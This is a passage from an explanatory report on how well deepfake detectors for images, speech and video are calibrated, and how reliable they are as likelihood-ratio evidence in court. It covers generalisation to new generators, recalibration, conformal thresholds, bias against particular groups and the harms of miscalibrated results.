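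Even that figure may not hold for other material. The images are frames from 49 authentic and 49 face-swapped videos, and the swaps all feature the actor Nicolas Cage, so a detector could score well partly by recognising him. The researchers took 32 frames from each video, discarded the unusable ones, and divided the rest into training, validation and test sets. Unless they put all the frames from each video in the same set, the test images included near-copies of the training images.

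They also limited the LRs with the ELUB method, but set the limits at one trillionth and about 3 million. Under the formula given earlier, a test with 156 images of each kind cannot support an LR above 157 or below 1/157, however well the detector separates the two kinds. The 1,083 training comparisons of each kind would raise the upper limit only to about 1,000.

Dimitri, Tondi and Barni (2025), in *Enhancing Synthetic Generated-Images Detection through Post-Hoc Calibration*, applied PAV both to the images used to fit it and to separate ones. They trained a detector on 30,000 authentic images and 30,000 synthetic ones from four generators, then calibrated it on several hundred images from other sources. The Cllr values were:

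| Method | Images used for fitting | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.349 | 0.705 |
| Logistic regression | 0.585 | 0.569 |
| Beta calibration (a more flexible curve) | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| PAV | 0.535 | 0.578 |

PAV was clearly the best method on the images used to fit it, but logistic regression was slightly better on separate images. All three methods were much better than no calibration. With the threshold kept at 0.5, calibration raised the average of the detector's accuracies on authentic and synthetic images from 71% to about 86%.

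That is still well below the 96% accuracy the detector had reached in its original test. The new synthetic images came from the same four generators, but Dimitri and colleagues collected them elsewhere and could not be sure that the people who made them had used the same settings. With faces from Bing's image generator, which was new to the detector, the scores also separated synthetic from authentic images less well. The probability that a random synthetic image scored above a random authentic one fell from about 0.94 to 0.76, which calibration cannot correct because it does not reorder the scores.

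### Partly synthetic recordings and video

A forger may replace only a few words of a genuine recording. Zhang and colleagues tested their toolkit on PartialSpoof, a collection of such recordings, but reported only EERs. Their best detector had an EER of 0.8% when deciding whether a recording contained any synthetic speech. Locating the synthetic parts was much harder, and the best of their own systems had an EER of 12.1%.

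An LR for partly synthetic speech would need carefully chosen hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues found that the joins between segments influenced one of their detectors most, and the synthetic speech itself much less. A high score may therefore be evidence of a cut rather than of AI. A journalist who removes a cough from an interview also leaves joins, so the authentic recordings in the calibration set should include some with ordinary edits. The detectors also transferred badly between datasets. The one trained on PartialSpoof had an equal error rate of 34.5% on ASVspoof 5, and the one trained on ASVspoof 5 had a rate of 20.2% on PartialSpoof.

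Even less work has been published on LRs for video. *Deepfake detection through PRNU and logistic regression analyses*, a student project with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, explored whether the sensor noise used in camera identification could expose face swaps in video. The face-swap study described above used video frames, but it calculated an LR for each image, while a court would need one for the whole clip.

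### What strength of evidence can these data support?

| Study | Synthetic material in the test | Size of the test | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* | Swaps featuring one actor | 156 comparisons of each kind | 0.020 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 voice generators | 6 speakers | 0.21–0.44 for the best vowel |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 speech attacks | About 681,000 recordings | 0.564 |
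| Dimitri and colleagues | 4 image generators | 840 images | 0.569 |
| Negroni and colleagues | 10 speech synthesis systems | Tens of thousands of recordings | 0.638 |

The smallest and most uniform test produced the lowest Cllr. Each study used different files, so the figures cannot be used to rank the detectors. No study used material from a court case. The YouTube interviews are closest to such material in their choice of speakers, and the ASVspoof 5 test set is closest in how the recordings reached the listener.

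The rule of thumb from body fluid analysis, that an LR should not exceed the number of independent data points under the alternative hypothesis, roughly limits the LR each study can support. The authentic recordings in the ASVspoof 5 test set come from 737 speakers, so they could support an LR of several hundred for "synthetic". The 240 authentic images in the separate test by Dimitri and colleagues could support an LR of at most 240, and the 49 authentic videos in the face-swap study at most 49. If Phonexia's detector uses the natural logarithm, an LLR of 10 would need genuine speech from about 22,000 independent sources.

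If nobody knows which generator the forger would have used, each generator tested counts as only one independent data point for a finding of "authentic", however many clips it produced. The 16 attacks in ASVspoof 5 could then support an LR no lower than about 1/16, which would turn even prior odds into a 94% probability that the recording is authentic. With Yang and colleagues' two generators, the limit would be 1/2 and the probability 67%.

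## What happens when the media come from a new generator?

When media come from a new generator, the software still uses its old formula to convert the score into a likelihood ratio, and the result looks no different from a correct one.

### One score, two meanings

In the bell-curve example, synthetic scores average 3 and authentic ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the score minus 1. Suppose that a new generator produces files with a mean score of 0 and the same spread. The correct formula for this generator is much flatter:

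LLR = 0.25 × score + 0.125

| Score | Reported LR | Correct LR if the alleged source is the new generator | Correct LR if half of all fakes come from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The software reports that a score of −1 favours authenticity by a factor of about 7, but the score is almost neutral if the alternative is that the new generator made the file. Such mistakes would be common, because 69% of the new generator's files score below 1, where the software reports evidence of authenticity, compared with 16% of the old generators' files. As in the earlier example with labels, a mixture of old and new generators weakens a finding of "authentic" more than one of "synthetic".

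The detector has lost both discrimination and calibration. Its equal error rate (EER) on the new generator's files is 40% instead of 16%, and no formula can lower it. The old formula is also too steep, which makes the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) 1.44, so users would do better to ignore the tool. With the correct formula, the Cllr would be 0.96. Recalibration would stop the tool from misleading people, but its output would still provide almost no information about this generator's files.

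Authentic files can shift too. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review that calls generalisation the central problem of detection, lists content, processing and capture device, as well as the generator, among the things that can change. If a phone's AI noise filter raised every score by 2, for real and cloned voices alike, the detector would lose only calibration. The EER would stay at 16%, but the correct LR for a score of 4 would fall from 20 to 2.7, and the share of authentic recordings with a reported LR of at least 20 would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

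### Can detectors still separate real from synthetic?

Most benchmarks measure how well detectors handle a new generator by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random synthetic item scores higher than a random authentic one. Guessing gives 50%. An early test used Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that people shared online in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on it, enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

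*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, many with false claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence that each fake was fake, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. On average, ten detectors built for images flagged 28% of the fakes and 12% of the genuine photographs. For a detector with those rates, the label "synthetic" has an LR of about 2.4, and the label "authentic" favours authenticity by a factor of only 1.2. Each detector's AUC was also 7 to 45 percentage points below its average on eight older benchmarks, so moving the threshold would not fix the problem.

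Some detectors in the test did better with one of their two labels. One flagged 23% of the fakes but only 1.7% of the photographs, which gives its "synthetic" label a likelihood ratio of about 13. Its "authentic" label still provided almost no evidence that an image was a photograph.

General-purpose AI models that accept images did better overall. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 60% of the fakes and flagged 1.6% of the photographs, which gives an LR of about 38. But these models partly rely on things other than traces of synthesis. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. If a jury has already heard that the sign survived, multiplying its odds by the model's LR would count that fact twice. In 12 posts, cropping removed both an indication of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text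 about the event. The models' average detection rate on those posts fell by 45 percentage points.

Two video benchmarks show larger losses. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real clips. They tested nine published detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs were 76% to 94% on a more conventional face-swap benchmark, but 44% to 70% on the new clips.

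The average doesn't show how much performance varies between generators. One detector had an AUC of 93% on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text and 27% on clips from Veo 3.1. Another had an AUC of 14% on clips from Grok Imagine, so it usually gave the fake a lower score than the real video. In that comparison, a low score was evidence that a video was fake, and an examiner would be wrong to report it as support for authenticity.

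In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. The generators produced 16,056 fake continuations. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 68% to 99% on public reference data but averaged between 44% and 57% on these videos. Specially trained multimodal models caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media. At that rate, the label "authentic" is almost no evidence that a video is real, even if the models never flag a real one.

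Speech detectors have recovered better. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) lists five detectors with equal error rates (EERs) of 0.1% to 0.4% on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark and 14% to 22% on its successor, ASVspoof 5. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that covers 14 collections, and many of its 15 systems had high EERs outside the domain of their training data. By July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* had reported an EER of 1.45% with a single threshold for all 14 collections.

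That is real progress, but some of it comes from training on data from the same collections. Xiao and Dang trained two versions of their own detector. When they added the training part of the Codecfake collection, the EER on Codecfake's test part fell from 5.0% to 0.1%, while the EER on ASVspoof 5, whose share of the training data had shrunk, rose from 2.6% to 3.4%. The commercial systems near the top of the leaderboard do not disclose their training data. The collections also become outdated. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that three widely used ones contain no speech from several systems released in 2024 and 2025.

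Old training data probably explains much of the failure on video as well. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine but fell from 87% to 67% on some clips from another generator, LTX 2.3. Retraining on LTX 2.3 instead of HunyuanVideo 1.5 lowered the average. A vendor that retrains often should do better than these published detectors, but new data may not help with every generator.

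### Is the calibration still right?

We cannot answer this question from the headline figures in these image and video benchmarks. Negroni and colleagues point out that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 mixes both kinds of loss, a problem that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes for image detectors. Only a few studies measure calibration on unfamiliar material.

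Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested this most directly. Biswas calibrated a face-swap detector on six familiar face-swap methods, then applied the same formula, unchanged, to 21 generators. The study measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability that an item is synthetic and the share of items given that probability that are synthetic. This error averaged 3 percentage points where the detector's AUC was above 85% and 45 points where the AUC was below 60%. The correlation between AUC and calibration error was −0.98, and it was nearly the same for all three calibration methods Biswas used.

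Labelled examples from the new generator almost completely repaired the calibration. For the generator PixArt, the detector's AUC was 43% and the frozen formula's calibration error was 51 percentage points. A formula fitted to labelled PixArt images reduced the error to about 2 points. About 100 labelled frames were usually enough, even for generators on which the detector was no better than guessing. A preliminary version of the study had found that labels did not help, but Biswas traced this to a fault in how the software sorted tied scores. The recalibrated detector still could not distinguish PixArt's images from real ones. Since 83% of the test frames were synthetic, it could only give nearly every image about an 83% probability of being synthetic, which amounts to an LR close to 1.

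In speech, the threshold can fail much more badly than the ranking. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, took a detector with an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from outside the laboratory. The EER rose to 11.2%, but at the old threshold the detector labelled 78.7% of the genuine recordings synthetic and missed only 0.3% of the fakes. The LR of the label "synthetic" fell from about 475 to 1.3, while the label "authentic" still had an LR of about 70 in favour of authenticity.

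In the bell-curve example, a finding of "authentic" loses most of its value. Here the reverse happened, because the scores for genuine speech had moved towards the synthetic side. A finding of "synthetic" is safer than a finding of "authentic" only if someone has checked how the detector scores authentic files like the disputed one.

In an even clearer case, the version of Xiao and Dang's detector with more training data flagged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings at the threshold that suited all their test collections together. Within each language, it separated real from synthetic speech with an EER below 2%, so almost all of these errors came from calibration. The version with less training data flagged at most 3.1% of genuine speech in any language. *AUDETER* (2025), which presents a speech collection for testing detectors on unfamiliar voices and unfamiliar generators separately,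 also found that detectors perform worse with either change.

### Do several detectors help?

If detectors fail on different generators, combining them could help. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested this on 4,080 recordings, 865 of them synthetic, from the development part of ASVspoof 5. Every recording had results from a small detector, a watermark test, and two comparisons with similar recordings in a reference collection, so every method of combination faced the same recordings. The fakes came from eight attack families, and the software scored each family's fakes with a formula fitted only to the other seven.

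| Method | EER | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average of three results | 11.9% | 0.261 |
| Learned weights | 11.9% | 0.084 |
| Learned weights plus gaps between results | 8.4% | 0.071 |
| Squared gaps instead | 8.3% | 0.071 |
| Nonlinear formula without the watermark or gaps | 8.7% | 0.076 |
| Best single large detector | 6.7% | 0.045 |

The proposed method includes the gaps between results because a disagreement between two results might be informative. It clearly beat the fixed average and the learned weights, but the squared gaps and the nonlinear formula did about as well, and one large detector beat all of them. The improvement over the fixed average and the learned weights may therefore come simply from a more flexible formula.

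Much of the gain came from a single attack family. On average, the small detector gave that family's fakes a 94.5% probability of being genuine, compared with 62.7% for genuine recordings. The comparison with similar recordings identified the same fakes with an equal error rate of 2%. A second method can therefore compensate for a detector that fails badly on a generator, if it works on that generator itself. The calibration errors are also encouraging, although all eight families came from the same benchmark and the genuine speech did not change.

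*The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) supports using a variety of networks in a detector. Two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 19% and 20% on sound effects from one unfamiliar generator, while the top entries, which combined several pretrained networks, performed well on them.

Experience with real disputes is less encouraging. Maura Grossman, who wrote with Grimm about AI-generated evidence, co-directs a Canadian team building a free, open-source tool for courts. The tool combines votes from several algorithms on whether AI generated an item. It seems effective in the laboratory, but Loriggio (2026), in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’*, reports that Grossman had tried it only twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms' results conflicted too much to be helpful.

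Agreement on a wrong answer is more dangerous than disagreement, which at least warns the user. For 222 of the 600 fakes tested by Yu and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems labelled the image "real", so a vote among those systems would have strongly favoured the wrong answer. Flagging an image whenever either of two systems flagged it did not reliably fix this, because it also added false positives. When Yu and colleagues paired image detectors with general-purpose models, the pair had a higher average accuracy on real and fake images than the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 combinations.

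### Calibrating on generators the detector has not seen

A laboratory can prepare for new generators by leaving out one known generator at a time, as in the test suggested earlier, and fitting the calibration formula to all the resulting scores. Because fakes from unseen generators tend to score lower, the formula is usually flatter. In the bell-curve example, a calibration set divided equally between the old and new generators would give the more cautious LRs in the last column of the table, 12 and 0.51.

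To test a detector on new generators, the laboratory has to leave whole families of related models out of the training set. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes its own first test with a generator left out as unreliable, partly because the training set still contained that generator's close relatives. In a stricter test, performance fell by two to eight percentage points on an unseen family. The drop was far larger in the video benchmarks, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how different the next generator is.

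This method estimates how well the detector will perform on an average new generator, assuming that future generators differ from past ones about as much as past ones differ from each other. It cannot guarantee anything about a particular generator. The formula will understate the strength of the evidence for some generators and overstate it for others.

### Tighter limits and refusals

A limit on the LR reduces the error caused by a wrong formula. If the laboratory has tested five generators, the rule of thumb used earlier would allow an LR no lower than 1/5 for a file from an unknown generator. The reported LR of 0.14 for a score of −1 would rise to 0.2, but the correct value for the new generator is 0.88. The limit guarantees that the software never overstates neutral evidence by more than a factor of five. It offers less protection if the detector ranks a generator's files backwards,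 and it discards good evidence when the generator is familiar.

The software could also withhold the LR when a file looks unfamiliar. The score alone is a poor guide to whether it is, because in the bell-curve example a typical file from the new generator scores 0, which is also an ordinary score for an authentic file. Biswas instead measured how uncertain the detector's predictions were across a batch of files from one source. This measure needed no labels and identified the generators with high calibration error almost perfectly (AUC 99%). A platform may be able to collect such a batch from one account or campaign, but a court usually has a single file.

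Systems that combine several detectors need to handle refusals carefully. *Fusion Under Component Failure* found that image detectors tend to abstain on the same files, so when one gives no score, a second often gives none either. It also describes a common programming shortcut that gives a file a score of 0.0 if the analysis crashes. The rest of the system then treats the crash as a confident finding that the file is real.

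A detector's refusal to classify a file can be evidence. If it declines 30% of synthetic files and 10% of authentic ones, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the file being synthetic. But calculating that ratio for a new generator requires files from it.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) proposes a stricter kind of refusal. The software tries to reconstruct the disputed image with every generator on a list and refuses to certify it if any of them can reproduce it closely, because anyone with that generator could have made the image. Otherwise, it certifies the image as authentic relative to the list. The certificate lists the generators, the thresholds and the calibration date, so a reader can see when it is out of date. Adding a generator requires recalibration but no retraining. The certificate does not cover generators that are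 not on the list, but a court can understand that limitation.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold from the ranks of calibration scores, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. In *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the software scores 5,000 authentic images that it has not used before and takes the 4,751st lowest score as its threshold. It labels any image with a higher score synthetic. A new authentic image then has at most a 5% chance of being labeled synthetic, provided that it is exchangeable with the 5,000, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them.

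The calculation uses no synthetic images, so a new generator cannot invalidate the 5% limit on real images labeled "synthetic". This is an advantage for anyone worried about false accusations, but the limit does not cover missed synthetic images. If the detector catches 90% of an old generator's images at this threshold, the label "synthetic" has an LR of at least 18. If it catches 10% of a new generator's images, the LR may be only 2.

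The guarantee also fails when authentic files no longer resemble those used to set the threshold. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) sets a threshold in this way on 3,000 genuine chest X-rays and states the same exchangeability condition. Photographs from a new phone, or X-rays from another hospital, may not meet that condition.

Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over all authentic files. If one group makes up 4% of uploads, a detector could meet that average while flagging 93% of the group's recordings and about 1.3% of the rest. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of this limitation for conformal methods in general.

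Newer versions of conformal prediction cover some kinds of change in the data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) allows the mixture of known groups to change, if the software can reliably estimate which group an item belongs to. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers a class of shifts that the user specifies in advance. A generator that nobody has seen may cause a shift that neither method covers.

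### Recalibrating on a schedule

Regular recalibration corrects the formula for generators that the laboratory has found and sampled. In the bell-curve example, it would lower the Cllr on the new generator's files from 1.44 to 0.96. The formula can become wrong again between updates. The seven generators that Shykula and colleagues used came out between July 2025 and March 2026, roughly one every six weeks, so a laboratory that recalibrated once a year could have been using a formula that accounted for none of them.

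*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) found that image detectors tend to mistake unfamiliar fakes for real images, and that adding one constant to the scores recovers much of the lost accuracy. This may be good enough for labels, but it can make LRs worse. In the bell-curve example, adding 1.5 puts the neutral point in the right place for the new generator. But it also raises the reported LR for a score of 4 from 20 to 90, when the correct value is 3.1. This happens because adding a constant leaves the slope too steep.

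Correcting the scores without any labels is even riskier. Zhou and Wang tested seven such corrections on their speech detector. The most successful one reduced the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%. On another collection, in which 96% of the recordings were synthetic, it made the detector accept every recording as genuine, because the correction assumed a roughly even mix of genuine and synthetic recordings. None of the seven was safe on both collections.

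Courts usually have more time than platforms to learn which generators could have made a video. A platform has to act within minutes or hours, perhaps before anyone has identified the generator. A court may examine the same video a year later, when the generators that existed at the time are better known. If someone first posted the video in February 2026, an examiner could recalibrate the detector with generators released by then and leave out LTX 2.3, which came out in March. Private and unreleased generators would still be missing from the test.

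## What harm does a miscalibrated result do?

A miscalibrated likelihood ratio (LR) does harm when it changes a decision. Suppose a defendant claims that a recording of a bribe is synthetic. A witness was in the room and the original file survives, so the prior odds that the recording is synthetic are 1 to 50, or about 2%. The detector reports an LR of 1,000, which makes the posterior odds 1,000 to 50, a probability of 95%, and the judge excludes the recording. If the correct LR for that score is only 10, the posterior odds are 10 to 50, a probability of 17%. Of 100 recordings with the same score and prior odds, about 83 would be genuine, and a judge who trusted the detector would exclude them all.

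The opposite error, overstating the evidence that a recording is authentic, helps forgers. Suppose the other evidence about a disputed voice message is evenly balanced and the detector reports an LR of 1/100. The message then seems to have a 1% chance of being a forgery. If the correct LR is 1/2, the chance is actually 33%.

Both courts would have done better without a detector. The first judge would have stayed at 2% and admitted the recording, which is also the right decision at 17%. The second court would have known the question was open and could have asked for the original file or the phone. With the detector's result, it is at 1% and has little reason to look further.

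Understating the evidence also does harm. If the correct LR in the bribery case is 1,000 and the examiner reports 10, the probability that the recording is synthetic appears to be 17% instead of 95%, and the jury may hear a fake. But the harm is limited, because an LR that is too close to 1 leaves the probability between the prior and the correct value. The judge therefore makes either the correct decision or the one they would have made without a detector. An overstated LR can lead to a decision that neither the prior nor the correct LR would support. This is a good reason to accept some understatement when test data are scarce.

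An experiment on lie detection suggests that people follow bad advice even when they would do better alone. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked participants to find lies in transcripts from a game show. Participants who used a poor AI adviser without being told its quality did worse than they did unaided. Their accuracy recovered when the researchers told them how good the adviser was. The task did not involve synthetic media, but a calibrated LR supplies the kind of information that participants lacked.

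### Real footage called fake

In March 2026, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Some people pointed to a frame from his 12 March speech in which he seemed to have six fingers. Euronews (2026) found five in higher-quality versions. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café and held up his hands. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called both videos fake. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that users also circulated a result from Hive's detector that gave the café video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated.

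Three expert teams examined the café video for the human rights organisation WITNESS and found no significant evidence of manipulation. They thought the blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode. The doubts continued even after a third video. The detectors did not start the rumour, which PolitiFact traces to 9 March, but they gave people who believed it an apparently objective result to quote.

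A probability of 96.9% is odds of about 31 to 1. Even if that figure were a sound LR of 31, it would not justify the conclusion people drew. Suppose the prior odds of a fake were 1 to 1,000, because the video was on a prime minister's own account and was filmed in a café that others could check. The probability of a fake would then be about 3%. And if portrait mode often produces such scores, the LR for a fake versus an authentic video filmed that way is much lower than 31.

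Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, then tested five detectors on 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war and on two AI-altered versions of each. One version had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by showing a ship sinking. The table gives the number of images that each detector called AI-generated, and the LR of that result for a photograph with a changed meaning.

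| Tool | Untouched | Retouched | Meaning changed | LR against untouched | LR against retouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 1.2 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 | No finite value | 1.3 |

Hive also flagged none of the untouched photographs and four of the retouched ones, but NewsGuard gives inconsistent figures for its results on changed meanings. All these LRs are rough because each group has only 15 photographs. Still, the last column shows how harm can arise when a tool correctly detects that AI edited a photograph, since that finding is almost no evidence that the event shown did not happen.

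Tools that look for a watermark make mistakes too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. False positives may also cost people their income. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) describes this danger for independent musicians.

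### Forgeries called real

In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on pictures from Meta's own generator, Muse Image. After simple cropping, the detector failed to identify more than half of them (Sarwar, 2026, *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos*). Even if such a tool never flags a real photograph, a clean result favours authenticity by a factor of less than 2. The correct LR of 1/2 in the voice message example is therefore realistic, and a user who took a clean result as proof would make about the same mistake as the court.

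A partly correct answer can also mislead. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Google's AI tools to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with a McDonald's mascot. The reply from Google's chatbot Gemini described the mascot as an addition to a real photograph of the two men, but the whole picture was synthetic.

Two US cases that Grossman and Grimm describe show how people can be harmed when others mistake fake media for real or real media for fake, although neither account blames a detector. In Maryland, a fake recording appeared to capture a school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received death threats and lost the post at that school, and some people stayed angry even after they knew it was fake. In Pennsylvania, the police accused a mother of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals,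 but the images turned out to be real. She too received death threats and could not return to work. A court did convict her of harassment, for sending anonymous messages.

Correcting a miscalibrated result later may not repair the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks did not fully undo the harm to a politician's reputation. A court could face a similar problem if it discovers a detector's mistake after the jury has heard the evidence.

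### One detector, many cases

When many people use the same detector, they share its mistakes. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini's check for Google's SynthID watermark kept repeating its first result for later images in the same chat. If a user uploaded a real photograph and then a synthetic one, Gemini reported no watermark in either. In the reverse order, it reported one in both. Schenk suspects that the chatbot confused the results after the detector returned them. If so, validating the detector alone would have missed the fault. Google fixed it worldwide in July 2026.

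A calibration fault can affect many decisions. According to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, Google was receiving a million verification requests a day by October. A fault that affected one request in a thousand would produce 1,000 wrong answers a day.

Sharing a detector also changes who suffers from its errors. Suppose there are 20 equally popular detectors, and each wrongly flags every recording from a different one of 20 equally popular phone models. The owner of any phone has a 1 in 20 chance of a false result, and a second detector will usually correct it. If everyone adopts the same detector, the number of false results stays the same, but they all fall on the owners of one model. Those owners get the same wrong answer from their bank, a newspaper and the court's expert, so the error looks like a confirmed result.

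The vendor can fix a shared fault for everyone at once, but the fix does not reopen earlier decisions. To find the affected cases, courts and platforms would need a record of which software version produced each result.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for each group

An LR can be correct for all files taken together and wrong for every group of people. Suppose 90% of authentic recordings come from group A and 10% from group B, which might differ in language, accent or type of phone. The detector gives a certain score to 40% of synthetic recordings from either group, 1% of authentic recordings from group A and 11% of authentic recordings from group B. Overall, 2% of authentic recordings get that score, so the detector reports an LR of 20.

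| | Share of authentic recordings with this score | Correct LR | Probability of "synthetic" at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 20 | 95% |
| Group A | 1% | 40 | 98% |
| Group B | 11% | 3.6 | 78% |

At this score, the likelihood ratio is half what it should be for group A and more than five times too high for group B, even though a test on a representative sample would show perfect calibration. Group B makes up a tenth of the speakers but accounts for 55% of the false alarms.

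Real differences can be larger. One version of Xiao and Dang's speech detector flagged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings as synthetic. Even if it caught every Russian fake, its "synthetic" label would have an LR of at most 1.08 for such recordings. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem. *Trusting AI Detectors?* (2026), a blog guide, cites a study in which they wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test. A flag on one of those essays would therefore have an LR of at most 1.6. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use simpler vocabulary and grammar.

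The evidence on devices is less direct. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed false positives on compression, blur and unusual lighting, and added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. People with cheap phones or slow connections, and witnesses to a war, may therefore face more false accusations than average.

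In *Deepfakes in Court*, Dalal, Gao and colleagues (2024) warn judges that detectors have proven biased on images and video of people, citing a fairness study by Xu and three colleagues. If a detector's error rates differ by skin tone, a court still has to ask whether a reported likelihood ratio of 20 is accurate for people with the same skin tone as the person in the video.

Calibrating separately for each group corrects the LRs but requires enough files from each. If a laboratory has only 50 independent authentic recordings from group B, the rule of thumb used earlier limits the LR for "synthetic" to 50, while thousands of recordings might support a much higher LR for group A. Members of group B would be safer from false accusations but would also find it harder to prove that someone had cloned their voice.

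### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the benefit people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, and that investigators later confirmed it was authentic. They argue that such a claim only needs to create doubt for a while, because the correction arrives after many people have made up their minds. Litigants, including defendants charged over the attack on the US Capitol, have also tried to dismiss evidence as fake in court.

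Experiments disagree about how well falsely calling a story misinformation works when the evidence is video. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. In one of the experiments with written reports, the claim cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. With video, the claims mostly had no significant effect.

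Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine video of one of two US politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher and leaned 0.9 points further towards thinking the video was manipulated.

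This does not quite contradict the earlier result. Schiff and colleagues compared the claim about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which may itself make a politician look weak. Belief that the video was fake also accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

Neither team showed participants a detector's result, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether detectors weaken or strengthen the liar's dividend. A calculation suggests that they could do either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that a viewer should assign to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose that 10% of damaging recordings are fake, and that 80% of the genuine ones carry a signed provenance record. The signed recordings are then beyond dispute, but out of every 1,000 recordings, 100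 are fake and 180 are genuine but unsigned, so the probability that an unsigned recording is fake rises from 10% to about 36%.

If the detector from the earlier example correctly labels a genuine unsigned recording "authentic", the probability of a fake falls from 36% to about 5%. If half of all fakes come from generators the detector misses, the same label lowers the probability only to 24%. If the detector wrongly returns "synthetic", with an LR of 18, the probability rises to 91%, and the liar has much better support than a bare denial.

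Liars can also choose their detector. *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (The Star, 2026) describes AFP's tests of text tools that flagged everything, including a Hungarian classic from 1916, and then offered to "humanise" the writing. A tool that flags everything has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1, whatever percentage it displays. A similar trick works with legitimate detectors. In NewsGuard's test, at least 6 of the 15 untouched photographs were flagged by at least one of the five detectors. If someone tries all five and publishes only an "AI-generated" result, that result has an LR of at most about 2.5, even if every fake would be flagged by at least one of the tools.

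## What do courts require, and what have they done so far?

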